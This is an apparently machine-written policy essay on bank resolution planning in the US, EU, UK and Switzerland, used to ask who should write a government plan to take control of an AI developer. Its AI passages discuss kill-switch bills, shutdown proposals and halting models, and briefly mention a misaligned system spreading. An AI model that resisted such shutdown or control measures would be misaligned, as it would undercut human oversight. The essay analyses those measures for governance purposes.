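# Who should write the takeover plan: bank living wills, authority-written resolution plans and AI developers

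## What a resolution plan is and who writes it

A resolution plan sets out how public authorities would handle a bank's failure, and is written while the bank is still open for business. Governments began to demand such plans after the financial crisis of 2008, when many of them rescued large banks with public money because they had no prepared way to let one fail. In the United States, large banks draft their own plans and regulators judge them, while in the European Union a public authority drafts the plan using data the bank supplies. A government that wanted to be able to take control of a company developing advanced AI would also need a plan made in advance, and would have to decide whether the company or a public authority should write it.

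### From Friday to Monday

American regulators usually close a failing bank on a Friday evening, which gives them the weekend to prepare for Monday. That morning, customers will try to pay with their cards, employers will run payrolls through the bank, and other banks will expect the payments it owes them. If these payments fail, the trouble spreads to people who never did business with the bank.

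Ordinary insolvency handles a bank failure badly because it begins with a court freezing claims on the company. An administrator then works out what the company owns and owes, while creditors wait, sometimes for years, for their share. A furniture maker can keep much of its value through this process, since its factory and timber are still there at the end. But a bank's depositors are its creditors, so freezing their claims locks up wages and rent money. A frozen bank also loses most of what made it worth buying, because depositors leave as soon as they can and trading partners treat the failure as grounds for cancelling contracts.

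Depositors withdraw their money even when a public agency is running the bank. Hill (2025) called this the "melting ice cube" problem in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, a speech he gave as acting chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and takes over insured banks that fail. One of his examples is IndyMac, a lender that failed in 2008. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion in two weeks from the successor bank that the FDIC had set up. He therefore prefers to sell a failed bank over the weekend, with the FDIC running it briefly as the fallback.

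In a resolution, public authorities, or managers following a prepared plan, handle a bank's failure so that its essential services continue. The resolution authority is the public body with the legal power to take over or break up the bank. In the United States this is the FDIC, and for the largest banks in the euro area it is the Single Resolution Board in Brussels.

The Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) is the international standard for these powers. The Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. The G20 leaders endorsed the standard in 2011, and its twelve principles have not changed since. The powers are drastic compared with ordinary insolvency. The authority should be able to step in before the bank's debts exceed its assets. It can dismiss the directors, override the shareholders,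 and move deposits and contracts to a buyer without anyone's consent. If no buyer appears, it can set up a bridge institution, a temporary company that keeps the critical functions going. It can also temporarily stop trading partners from cancelling contracts because of the takeover. If the authority closes the bank instead, customers should regain access to their transaction accounts promptly, and the Board gives seven days as an example.

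Nobody can use powers like these well at short notice unless someone already knows which services must not stop, which legal entity provides them, and who might buy them.

### Two kinds of plan, and a loose phrase

Banks and authorities prepare for trouble with two kinds of plan. A recovery plan is the bank's own plan for saving itself before it fails, for instance by raising capital or selling a business line. A resolution plan covers how to deal with the bank if recovery does not work and it fails. *Resolution Planning in the United States*, a guide by the law firm Davis Polk, makes the same distinction.

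People use "living will" more loosely, some for the entire range of contingency planning and others for any resolution plan. The narrower meaning of a resolution plan that the bank itself writes is more useful for discussing authorship.

The Financial Stability Board splits the work by document. The bank maintains the recovery plan. The resolution authority prepares the resolution plan, and the bank's senior management has to provide the input the authority needs for it. For a bank active in several countries, the authority of its home country leads the drafting. The finished plan should identify

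- the functions that have to continue,
- the options for preserving them or winding them down,
- the data the authority will need from the bank,
- the barriers to carrying the plan out, and what to do about them,
- the way out of public control at the end.

The bank should also be able to show that it can produce the essential information quickly. The Board gives 24 hours as an example. So under the standard, the bank supplies facts for the resolution plan, and the body that would have to act on the plan drafts it.

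### Who writes what

In the best-known American system, large banking groups write their own resolution plans. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires this of groups above a certain size. The threshold was originally $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised it in 2018. These plans, known as Title I plans, assume that the ordinary Bankruptcy Code applies, but the company that goes bankrupt need not be the bank. In the strategy that Hill describes for some of these groups, the parent company files for bankruptcy while the banks beneath it keep operating.

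Large insured banks file a separate insured depository institution (IDI) plan, which helps the FDIC resolve the bank itself under deposit-insurance law. Title II of Dodd-Frank lets the FDIC take over a failing financial group when bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, and the FDIC has to do its own planning for such takeovers.

| Plan | Who drafts it | What the other side does |
|---|---|---|
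| US: Title I plan (Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(d)) | The banking group | The FDIC and the Federal Reserve review it |
| US: IDI plan (FDIC regulation) | The insured bank | The FDIC reviews it and would carry out the resolution |
| US: Title II planning (Dodd-Frank Act, Title II) | The FDIC | The group's own filings inform it |
| EU: recovery plan (Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive) | The bank | The supervisor assesses it |
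| EU: resolution plan (same directive) | The Single Resolution Board or a national resolution authority | The bank supplies data and must cooperate |
| UK: recovery and resolution plans | The bank drafts the recovery plan, the Bank of England the resolution plan | Major banks also assess their own readiness for resolution |
| Switzerland: recovery, emergency and resolution plans | The bank drafts the recovery and emergency plans, the regulator FINMA the resolution plan | FINMA reviews what the bank drafts |

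Roughly speaking, banks write resolution plans in the United States and authorities write them in Europe. But the FDIC also does its own planning, using what firms have written. Hill describes this for clearing houses, the companies that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. They send "recovery and wind-down" plans to their supervisors, and the FDIC draws on those for its own firm-specific planning.

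The IDI plan has also become less like what most people would call a plan. In April 2025 the FDIC waived the requirement that banks build it around a bridge bank. It also dropped the test of whether the plan was credible and much of the speculative analysis of failure scenarios. It still requires mostly operational information for selling the bank quickly or running it briefly, including proof that the bank can rapidly set up a virtual data room, a secure online store of records for possible buyers. The bank is formally the plan's author, but its task is now close to that of a European bank answering its authority's requests for data.

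Switzerland is also a mixed case. FINMA writes the resolution plan for the global group, but the bank writes the emergency plan for keeping its systemically important Swiss functions going, which is effectively a resolution document. The country labels are still useful shorthand, but a government designing a new system would be copying or avoiding a particular allocation of tasks, and most countries have more than one.

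### What a takeover plan would be

A takeover plan, by analogy, sets out in advance how a government would take control of an AI developer's models, computing and operations. No government has published one, so the statements below about its contents are inferences from banking.

Much of the Financial Stability Board's list carries over to a plan for an AI developer. Whoever writes the plan would have to know which outside services depend on the developer's models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on British financial services, describes how a bank or insurer can run an important service on a single outside model provider with no rehearsed way to continue without it. They would also have to know who owns the data centres, which engineers can keep the system running, and where the model weights are (the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with access can copy).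 A government might also take over a developer to stop something, such as a training run or a group of autonomous agents, while the ordinary customer service goes on, so the plan would need a part covering this, which bank plans mostly lack.

The most important difference for authorship is the state of the company. Bank resolution starts when a firm is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of becoming so again. By then the shareholders have little value left to protect, and the managers cannot keep the bank open without the authority's help. An AI developer facing a takeover may be solvent, successful and opposed to it. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, cites a March 2026 Bloomberg report that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion in annualised revenue during a feud with the Pentagon. A company in that position has lawyers, money and customers, and can keep operating without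 the authority's help.

Governments have already begun to restrict what financially healthy AI developers can offer, but so far they have left the companies in their owners' hands. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The advocacy group ARI says the administration also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

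A developer that expects a takeover can also try to avoid it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a laboratory supervised by contract can withdraw, restructure, or move its work to another jurisdiction when it faces a stop that would make it lose years of work. A statute would reach further than a contract, but a developer could still move its work before the takeover order arrived, and one that had helped write the plan would know what to move first.

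If a developer goes broke, the banking model fits much better, but even that case is poorly prepared for. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law-firm note, describes the overlap between AI and bankruptcy law as largely unexplored, and warns that model weights may be impossible to transfer without somebody's consent or a regulator's clearance. A bank resolution authority can transfer a failed bank's assets without consent.

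### What has been published

As of autumn 2026, no published proposal seems to work out a living will for an AI developer, and none sets out a takeover plan, though several are closely related.

The nearest is Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, who translates six mechanisms of post-2008 bank regulation into rules for AI laboratories. In one row of his comparison table, he translates living wills into "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", which are advance commitments for safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models. He expects that writing them would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. He also notes that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause, which he thinks increases the need for a formal equivalent of a resolution plan. But the idea appears only in that row, and none of the five deliverables he lists is such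 a plan. He doesn't say who would write the plans, and they cover shutting down models while the company remains in charge of itself.

Mehta acknowledges limits to the analogy with banking, and two of them bear directly on takeover. An AI laboratory has no balance sheet of capability that an auditor could check, so it would be harder to tell when to intervene. And if a misaligned AI system spreads, no authority has an equivalent to a central bank's power to flood the financial system with money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws on banking more broadly, citing the special regime for the world's most important banks and suggesting obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance. It does not specify who would plan for what.

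Legislators have concentrated on shutting models down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running and to cut off its users. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control or at least ten deaths, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for not complying. The company would have to preserve the model weights, and the rules could call for moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Resolution planners are also concerned with this kind of continuity, but the bill would not require anyone to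 write a resolution plan or give the government power to run the company.

California has received two proposals of the same kind, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarises in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic's proposal would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, including its use and further development inside the company. OpenAI's would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears. Under both proposals, the developer would keep its models and management.

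Other work plans for the aftermath of a failure. Ramzanali wants Congress to have its reforms ready before an AI market crash. He would turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, separate the companies that build models from those that own data centres, and refuse bailouts, but none of his chapters covers a resolution regime. *AI Debris* (2026) offers a protocol for withdrawing failed AI systems, in which the organisation itself names a responsible officer and documents the remaining risk. The paper concedes that organisations with a failed system have good reason to avoid assigning blame, and it expects a protocol to work better if regulators or large customers impose it. The authorship problem therefore arises even when a single system is retired, where the company has much less at stake than in a takeover.

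*AI 132 Part 2* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested the United States could give up some of its existing options to commandeer or expropriate companies. Anyone who agrees with him will object to preparing a takeover plan at all, whoever writes it.

A government that wants a takeover plan has to decide whether it or the developer should write the plan, or which parts each should write. The developer knows where the weights are and what would break, but the government would have to carry out the plan, possibly against the developer's resistance.

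## Plans written by the bank and judged by regulators

Under Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking group writes the plan for its own failure, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC decide together whether the plan is good enough. The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012, so the arrangement now has a long record.

### What the bank has to write

The filing threshold has been $250 billion in assets since 2018, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A foreign bank's worldwide assets count towards it, so dozens of foreign groups have to file even though many do little business in the United States.

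At first every group filed a plan every year. Since the agencies revised their rule in 2019, the eight largest American groups have filed every two years and the others every three. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists full, targeted and reduced plans. The eight largest groups alternate between full and targeted plans. A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity and any topics the agencies choose for that round. Most foreign groups file reduced plans, which mainly report what has changed since the previous plan.

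A full plan starts with facts about the group: who owns what, what each company owes, which companies have guaranteed each other's debts, who the main trading partners are, and who holds the collateral. The bank must then say which companies would go into bankruptcy, which services would continue and where the money would come from. It publishes a summary, and the rest stays confidential.

The agencies require the bank to plan for failure in a severe recession without counting on extraordinary government support. The bank otherwise chooses its own strategy, and most of the largest groups have settled on single point of entry, in which only the parent company goes bankrupt. The parent holds spare cash and has sold long-term bonds to investors. When losses mount in its subsidiaries, the parent passes its money down to them, usually under a contract signed in advance, and then files for bankruptcy.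 Its shareholders and bondholders bear the losses.

This depends heavily on timing. Suppose the subsidiaries would need $60 billion in cash to get through the weeks after the filing, and the group has $75 billion and is losing $5 billion a day. The board has to file within three days, because after that the group will have too little cash to carry out the plan. The agencies therefore expect a bank to keep estimating how much cash and capital its subsidiaries would need, and to use the estimates to set triggers, or thresholds that force the board or senior managers to make a decision.

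The Federal Reserve and the FDIC are reluctant to let bank managers decide alone when to act on a plan. Bloomfield and Wellman, in *FRB and FDIC Cast a Critical Eye on Resolution Plans*, report that the agencies faulted the triggers in the 2018 plans of Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. None of the four had a trigger tied to capital, and one relied entirely on its managers' discretion. The agencies also declined when banks asked them to endorse single point of entry as a credible strategy, pointing out that nobody had yet tested it.

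### How the agencies judge it

Under the Act, a plan must be "credible" and allow an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. Congress did not define "credible", and the agencies have given it meaning through their rule, guidance and letters to banks. *Citigroup's Resolution Planning Shortcomings*, by bankregblog, describes the two grades of fault now in the rule. A deficiency is a weakness that "could undermine the feasibility of" the plan. A shortcoming is a weakness or gap that raises questions about feasibility but that the agencies do not both consider a deficiency.

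A bank with a shortcoming has to deal with it in its next plan and faces no penalty in the meantime. A deficiency can lead to sanctions, which Boyle and Scrafford, in *Raising the bar on living wills*, describe in order of severity:

1. The agencies tell the bank in writing what is wrong. It has 90 days to submit a revised plan, unless they set a shorter or longer period.
2. If the revised plan is still inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity rules, or limit the bank's growth, activities or operations.
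3. If the bank has not fixed the plan within two years of that decision, the agencies can order it to sell assets or operations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires them to consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators, before they do so.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have to agree at every step. If only one of them thinks a plan is deficient, the bank faces no sanction.

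A plan that passes does not bind anyone. Under the Act, a bankruptcy court can disregard it, and so can the FDIC if it takes over the group under Title II. The agencies are therefore judging a forecast of what the bank's managers and a court would do, though they can test parts of it.

### The years when plans failed

The agencies gave their first serious verdict in August 2014, on plans that 11 large banks had filed the previous October. They considered many of the banks' assumptions unrealistic or poorly supported, particularly those about how customers, trading partners, investors, clearing houses and regulators would behave. This mattered because a failure is much easier to plan if trading partners keep trading and foreign regulators leave the bank's money where it is. The agencies also said that the banks had not made, or even identified, the structural changes needed for an orderly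 failure. Boyle and Scrafford quote FDIC board members saying that the plans did not show how any of the banks could enter bankruptcy "without precipitating a financial crisis".

The FDIC's board found all 11 plans not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the 90-day deadline never started. The agencies told the banks to improve their plans by July 2015 and warned that they might use their formal powers if the banks did not. The agencies wanted simpler legal structures, shared services that would survive the failure of one company in the group, and records that managers could produce quickly in a crisis. They also wanted changes to derivatives contracts so that trading partners could no longer cancel a contract with one company because another company in the group had failed.

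In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banking groups: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible, so neither bank had to resubmit under threat of sanctions. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan, though it also had shortcomings.

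Jonathan Gould, who as Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, has since attacked the way the agencies handled these years. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he says the agencies added requirements a few months before the 2013 plans were due, commented on those plans in August 2014, clarified the comments in February 2015, and told the banks to skip a year. They then failed the plans of more than half of the largest banks for missing expectations that, he says, nobody had published before.

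*Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, supports part of this complaint. The office examined the agencies' review procedures and interviewed officials and banks. It found that the agencies had disclosed little about how they assessed plans, and recommended that they publish their assessment frameworks. It also thought annual filing left too little time for the agencies to finish a review and for the banks to act on it. The 2019 rule largely fixed this second problem by lengthening the time between filings. Because the office was examining the review process, its findings don't show whether any of the plans would have worked.

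The five rejected banks had until October 2016 to revise their plans, much longer than 90 days. Four of them satisfied the agencies. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They said they would also cap the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer businesses if it failed again. Wells Fargo submitted another revision by the end of March 2017, and in April the agencies accepted it and lifted the restrictions.

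This is the only time the agencies have gone as far as the second step, and they have never ordered a bank to sell anything because of its plan. The restrictions were fairly mild for a bank that did most of its business inside the United States. Still, Wells Fargo fixed in about four months what it had failed to fix in the previous eight, which is some evidence that the sanctions can work well short of a forced sale.

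The agencies disagreed again in 2024, over the plans that the eight largest groups had filed the year before. FDIC (2024) reports that the agencies found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to wind down their derivatives. They agreed that the weakness was a shortcoming at the other three banks, but the FDIC considered Citigroup's a deficiency and the Federal Reserve did not. Because both agencies must agree on a deficiency, Citigroup's weakness counted as a shortcoming.

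The agencies' test of Citigroup is directly relevant to who should draft the plan. The agencies asked the bank to work out its wind-down under conditions different from those in its plan, and found that it had limited ability to do so. Citigroup had prepared for the failure it had described, but a real failure was unlikely to follow that description. A reviewer who had only read the plan would have had trouble noticing this weakness.

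### The clean result of 2026

In May 2026 the agencies identified no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans from the eight largest American groups and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). The table compares this result with earlier rounds for the eight American groups.

| Plans filed | Kind of plan | What the agencies jointly found |
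|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Full | Deficiencies at five groups |
| 2017 | Full | Shortcomings at four groups |
| 2019 | Full | Shortcomings at six groups |
| 2021 | Targeted | A shortcoming at one group |
| 2023 | Full | Shortcomings at four groups |
| 2025 | Targeted | None |

One explanation is that the plans got better. The Federal Reserve says that all four banks with derivatives weaknesses have dealt with them. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes notes by professional firms, describes other improvements that the agencies recognised in their letters. The banks had run exercises in which they sold assets faster, delayed non-critical payments and drew on backup sources of cash. They had also tried to identify the foreign regulators whose consent they would need.

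The kind of plan also matters, because targeted plans give reviewers less to look at, and the two rounds with the fewest faults were both rounds of targeted plans. The drop from one shortcoming in 2021 to none in 2025 is much smaller than the improvement suggested by the comparison with 2023.

But there are also good reasons to think the review became softer. The Mondaq analysis links the milder letters to the administration's deregulatory policy and to staff shortages at the agencies. The letters gave most of the banks only two broad areas to work on before 2027, whereas earlier letters had contained detailed instructions. And when the agencies concluded that the four banks had fixed their derivatives weaknesses, they cited checks by the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. These employees are independent of the staff who wrote the plans, but they still work for the banks, so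 the banks were now judging some of their own work.

The foreign results are even weaker evidence about the quality of the plans. Most of these groups file reduced plans, and the Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) includes a single template letter for 53 of them.

The best evidence for a softer review came in September, when the agencies published letters on 15 more plans, filed the previous October. One was from American Express, whose earlier plan had passed in March 2017 with no shortcomings, as had those of 14 other regional and credit card banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2017). The 2019 rule then released American Express from filing. In its new plan, American Express (2025) explains that it had to file again because it moved into a higher regulatory category in August 2024.

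*Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that this time the agencies questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible, but issued no formal deficiencies to it or to any of the other 14 groups. They didn't call the problem a shortcoming either, although the rule defines a shortcoming as a weakness that raises questions about feasibility, and "significant uncertainty" seems to fit that definition. Either the agencies had become reluctant to use the word, or they apply the definition more loosely than its wording suggests.

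Gould voted against the American Express letter, though for nearly the opposite reason. He thought the agencies were being unfair to the bank. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) reports his complaint that they told the bank to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it did not. He also said that the changes most likely to protect the company from later sanctions would be costly and inappropriate for it. An informal warning can leave a bank less informed than a formal finding would, because the agencies have to identify the faulty parts of a plan when they declare it deficient.

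The plans of the eight largest groups probably improved, at least on derivatives, and the agencies probably also became less willing to record a fault. The full plans due in 2027 should be a better test, unless the agencies change the process first. In *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, Hill says the FDIC expects to reconsider parts of the process with the Federal Reserve.

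### What changed inside the banks

Much of the effect of Title I has come from changes that banks made to their businesses so that their plans would pass, although a bank could in principle satisfy its reviewers by improving only the document.

Legal structure is the clearest case. The agencies expect banks to simplify their subsidiary structures so that a company providing a critical service can keep running or be sold when others fail. Gould, who dislikes the policy, says that banks have reorganised because of it and now have to consider failure whenever they change their structure. Bloomfield and Wellman report that the four foreign banks in the 2018 review had shrunk their American operations since 2015 and had adopted a version of single point of entry in which only one American subsidiary would go bankrupt. Other post-crisis rules were pushing foreign banks in the same direction, so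 the plans don't fully explain these changes.

The estimates of cash and capital have become working limits on how banks operate. RLAP and RCAP concern whether each important subsidiary has enough liquidity and capital, or can get it from the parent. RLEN and RCEN are estimates of what the subsidiaries would need once the parent files for bankruptcy. Gould says these requirements can restrict a bank while it is healthy. He also says they could help determine when a large group goes into bankruptcy, because banks have built them into their internal rules. Banks once hired him to validate the models behind the requirements, and he considers those models highly dependent on assumptions and less rigorous than other financial models.

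Eighteen large international banks also agreed in 2014 to a protocol that limits their right to cancel derivatives with each other when one of them enters resolution. The agencies had asked for something like this in their letters, but no bank could have made the change by redrafting its own plan, because the other party to each contract had to agree. In 2017 regulators made similar terms compulsory for the largest groups. If a plan depends on the cooperation of outsiders, someone with power over them may have to obtain it.

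Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, tested whether living wills changed what investors charge banks for funding. If investors expect the government to rescue a bank, they will fund it cheaply, so a living will that made failure more plausible should raise the bank's costs. To estimate what those costs would have been without the living-will rule, they used a method called synthetic control. They combined banks not covered by the rule into an artificial comparison bank whose past costs tracked those of the covered banks, and then measured how far the two sets of costs moved apart.

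They estimate that living wills raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of its total funding costs. The effect was larger at banks that had already looked systemically important, and most of it came from the cost of equity. The cost of deposits barely changed. This fits their explanation, because deposit insurance protects most depositors with or without a rescue. They roughly estimate that the implicit subsidy fell by $42 billion a year.

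This is the best quantitative evidence that living wills had any effect beyond the documents themselves. But the Dodd-Frank Act imposed other requirements on large banks in the same years, including stress tests, and a comparison with smaller banks cannot easily separate their effects from those of the plans. The study also measures what investors believed, and they may have decided that the government was more willing to let a bank fail, without having any view on whether the bank's plan would work.

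### Gould's case, and the case for making banks write

Gould has become the most prominent critic of the process inside the American government. He used to draft resolution plans for a living, and he includes his former colleagues in what he calls the "resolution planning industry", meaning the departments at banks and regulators, and the consultants and lawyers, whose work depends on the plans. His criticism of the plans' usefulness therefore deserves some weight, although a lighter process would suit the banks his office supervises.

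His legal objection is that the agencies have imposed binding requirements through guidance and letters, without the public consultation that a rule needs. Banks treated the 2016 guidance as compulsory because the agencies could ultimately break them up. When he abstained from the vote on the May 2026 letters, he accepted that they were mild but said the agencies were still adding demands in the same way. In a statement published by his office, the OCC (2026), he describes how the process grew from planning to "planning plus capabilities", and then also required assurance that the capabilities exist.

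He also doubts that anyone would use the plans. He says they are so long that they look like a compliance exercise rather than something managers could consult in a crisis, and that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan when it collapsed in 2023. He thinks regulators have pushed banks too far towards organising themselves around possible failure, when they should be organised to serve customers. He would have banks file plans every five to ten years, and would either drop the requirements in the guidance or put them through proper rulemaking.

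Even so, Gould thinks it makes sense for the bank to write a Title I plan, because the bank would also carry it out. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the company's managers prepare the filing and propose a plan to the court, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have no real role in the process and no experience with it. He rejects IDI plans because the FDIC would carry out those resolutions. He says the FDIC should not hand the job it exists to do to a third party, least of all the bank it would be taking over, and he supported the agency's June 2026 proposal to cut those plans back, according to the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026).

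If this distinction is right, it counts against letting an AI developer write its own takeover plan. Gould was not discussing AI, so this is an inference from banking. In a takeover, the government would act and the developer's managers would lose control, which is much more like an FDIC takeover than a bankruptcy that the managers run themselves.

The strongest argument for making a bank write its own plan is that its managers learn how the bank works. A large group may have hundreds of subsidiaries that share staff, software and premises, and in normal times nobody needs to know which ones would stop working if another failed. Bloomfield and Wellman describe how the 2019 guidance makes the largest banks find out. Each bank must identify the payment and clearing systems it relies on, trace which of its companies and main clients use each one, and write a playbook for what it would do if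 a system restricted its access. An outside author would have to get this information from the bank's staff anyway, and might not know what to ask.

The agencies' reviews contain some evidence that banks had things to learn. In 2018, the agencies found fault with how one of the four foreign banks had mapped the services that the group's foreign companies supplied to its American subsidiaries. But in most of the documented cases, the bank learned something after a regulator had asked a specific question or run a test. For example, the banks had been writing plans for more than a decade before the agencies found the derivatives weaknesses.

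That makes it hard to attribute the learning to the bank's having written the plan. The agencies could have demanded the same maps, playbooks and exercises without asking the bank for a strategy. Gould favours something close to this for failed banks, with the FDIC improving its own ability to resolve them and his office making sure the FDIC gets the information it needs in time. The bank would no longer decide which failure everyone prepares for, and the Citigroup test suggests that this may be the part of the job it does least well.

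## Plans written by the authority from the bank's data

In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board writes the resolution plans for large banks and for smaller ones that operate across borders. At the start of 2017 it was responsible for 141 banks with over 80% of the area's banking assets, according to *Single Resolution Board* (2017), a report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies. National authorities write the plans for the remaining 3,250 or so banks.

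The European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), better known as the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, governs planning in all member states. The Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation makes the Board responsible for planning for its own banks. A team of Board staff and national officials drafts each plan. The authorities must review each plan at least once a year, and the bank must promptly report any change that could make its plan out of date.

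### What the bank hands over

The authority can require a bank to cooperate in drafting the plan and to supply all the information needed to write it and carry it out. The bank's supervisor, which for the largest banks is the European Central Bank (ECB), passes on the information it already has. The Board collects the rest from the bank, mostly on standard templates that cover the bank's debts, its critical functions, and the payment and settlement systems it uses. The authority can also require a bank to keep detailed records of its financial contracts and be able to produce them within a set time.

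Banks contribute judgements as well as facts. On the template for critical functions, a bank assesses which of its own activities the economy could not easily do without, and the team then reaches its own view. The bank therefore has early influence on a question that shapes the rest of the plan. The Board also holds workshops with banks, and in 2016 it used them to discuss how much capital and long-term debt each bank might need to absorb losses.

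The Board wrote the plans, but it had few ways to check what banks told it and lacked some of the information the ECB held. The European Court of Auditors found that by 2017 the Board had never inspected a bank on site, alone or with the ECB. It had to make special requests to the ECB for some information about banks' capital and liquidity, and it received the results of ECB inspections only in part and not always promptly. The Board replied that it was revising its information-sharing agreement with the ECB. It had also asked banks to improve their information systems, because many of them could not produce the data needed for a resolution.

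### From the data to a strategy

Once the team has identified the bank's critical functions, it asks whether ordinary insolvency would be good enough. Insolvency is the default, and the Board has to rule it out before it can plan a resolution. The team first checks whether insolvency is credible, meaning that it would not seriously damage the financial system or leave guaranteed deposits unprotected. If so, the team checks whether it is also feasible. For example, a deposit guarantee scheme has to pay each depositor up to €100,000 within a fixed time, so the bank's computers must be able to report how much each depositor is owed.

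If insolvency fails these tests and resolution is in the public interest, the team chooses a strategy. The authority could sell the business, move it to a bridge institution, or transfer some of the assets to a separate company that manages them. It could also use a bail-in, cancelling part of the bank's debt or converting it into shares.

Suppose a bank has assets of €100 billion and debts of €94 billion, and then loses €8 billion. Its assets are now worth €92 billion, €2 billion less than it owes. If the authority wipes out the old shareholders and converts €8 billion of bonds into new shares, the bank owes €86 billion and again has €6 billion of capital. The former bondholders now own the bank, which can open on Monday.

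This works only if the bank has issued enough debt of a kind the authority can convert without causing a panic. The authority therefore sets a minimum amount of capital and suitable debt for each bank, known as the minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities (MREL). The team also decides which companies in the group would enter resolution. As in the American plans, this may be the parent alone.

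Under the directive, the authority has to plan both for a failure confined to one bank and for a failure during a wider crisis. It cannot count on emergency loans from the central bank or on extraordinary public support, apart from a resolution fund that banks pay for. Among other things, the plan must include

- an estimate of how long each main step would take,
- a demonstration of how critical functions could be separated from the rest of the bank,
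- the options for keeping access to payment systems,
- the process for valuing the business,
- any opinion the bank has expressed about the plan.

While drafting the plan, the authority also assesses whether the bank is resolvable, meaning that liquidating or resolving it would be feasible and credible while avoiding serious harm to the financial system as far as possible. In Europe, the same authority therefore writes the plan and is its main judge, which is not the case under Title I.

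A banking group with subsidiaries in several countries needs a plan that several authorities accept. The authorities have four months to agree, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates banking rules across the EU, can help them. If they still disagree, the authority responsible for the group decides. Unless the EBA has settled the matter, an authority responsible for a subsidiary can then reject the group plan and write its own for the companies in its jurisdiction, so one group could have two plans written by different authorities.

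### Removing impediments

A substantive impediment is a feature of a bank that would seriously obstruct its resolution, such as a legal structure too tangled to separate in time. The authority can order the bank to remove it, but the bank has the right to propose its own remedy first. The directive lays down the procedure:

1. The authority notifies the bank in writing of the impediment.
2. The bank has four months to propose a remedy. If the problem is that it has too little capital or convertible debt to meet its requirements, it has two weeks.
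3. The authority consults the supervisor and decides whether the remedy would work.
4. If it would not, the authority orders a different one. It has to show why the bank's proposal would fail and why its own is proportionate. The bank then has one month to propose a plan for complying.

The bank can appeal against both the finding and the order. An authority can make a bank sell assets, give up a line of business, hold back a new product or reorganise its companies. It can order a sale as soon as it has rejected the bank's own remedy, without the two-year wait that American regulators face.

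Letting the bank propose a solution first makes sense because its managers are likely to know the least disruptive way to fix the problem. But they also have good reason to propose the cheapest change that the authority might accept. To reject that proposal, the authority has to explain in detail why it would fail, and much of the evidence will have come from the bank.

Once the authority has notified a bank of a substantive impediment to its resolution, the authority's duty to draw up a plan is suspended until it has accepted or ordered a remedy. A bank with a serious obstacle to its resolution may therefore spend months without a finished plan, although it needs a plan more than most banks do.

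### What the bank may see

A European bank does not see the full resolution plan that the authority writes for it. The directive only requires the authority to give the bank a summary of the plan's key elements. The Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation refers instead to the plan's significant elements, which may be more than a summary. The Board considers this difference between the two laws unintentional.

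In the early years, the Board told banks very little about their plans. The European Court of Auditors reports that by 2017 the Board had told them such things as possible impediments to resolution and how much loss-absorbing capital and debt the group might need. The auditors found no comments from banks in the plans they examined. The Board replied that banks could not have commented before it adopted these plans, because they were the first it had disclosed in summary, and that later versions would reflect banks' feedback.

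From 2017, the detailed technical notes behind each plan went to the drafting authorities and the ECB, but not to the Board members who approve the plan or the committee of authorities from the countries where the bank operates. The auditors objected that these officials lacked important information, including alternative strategies. The Board replied that the plans themselves contained the alternatives.

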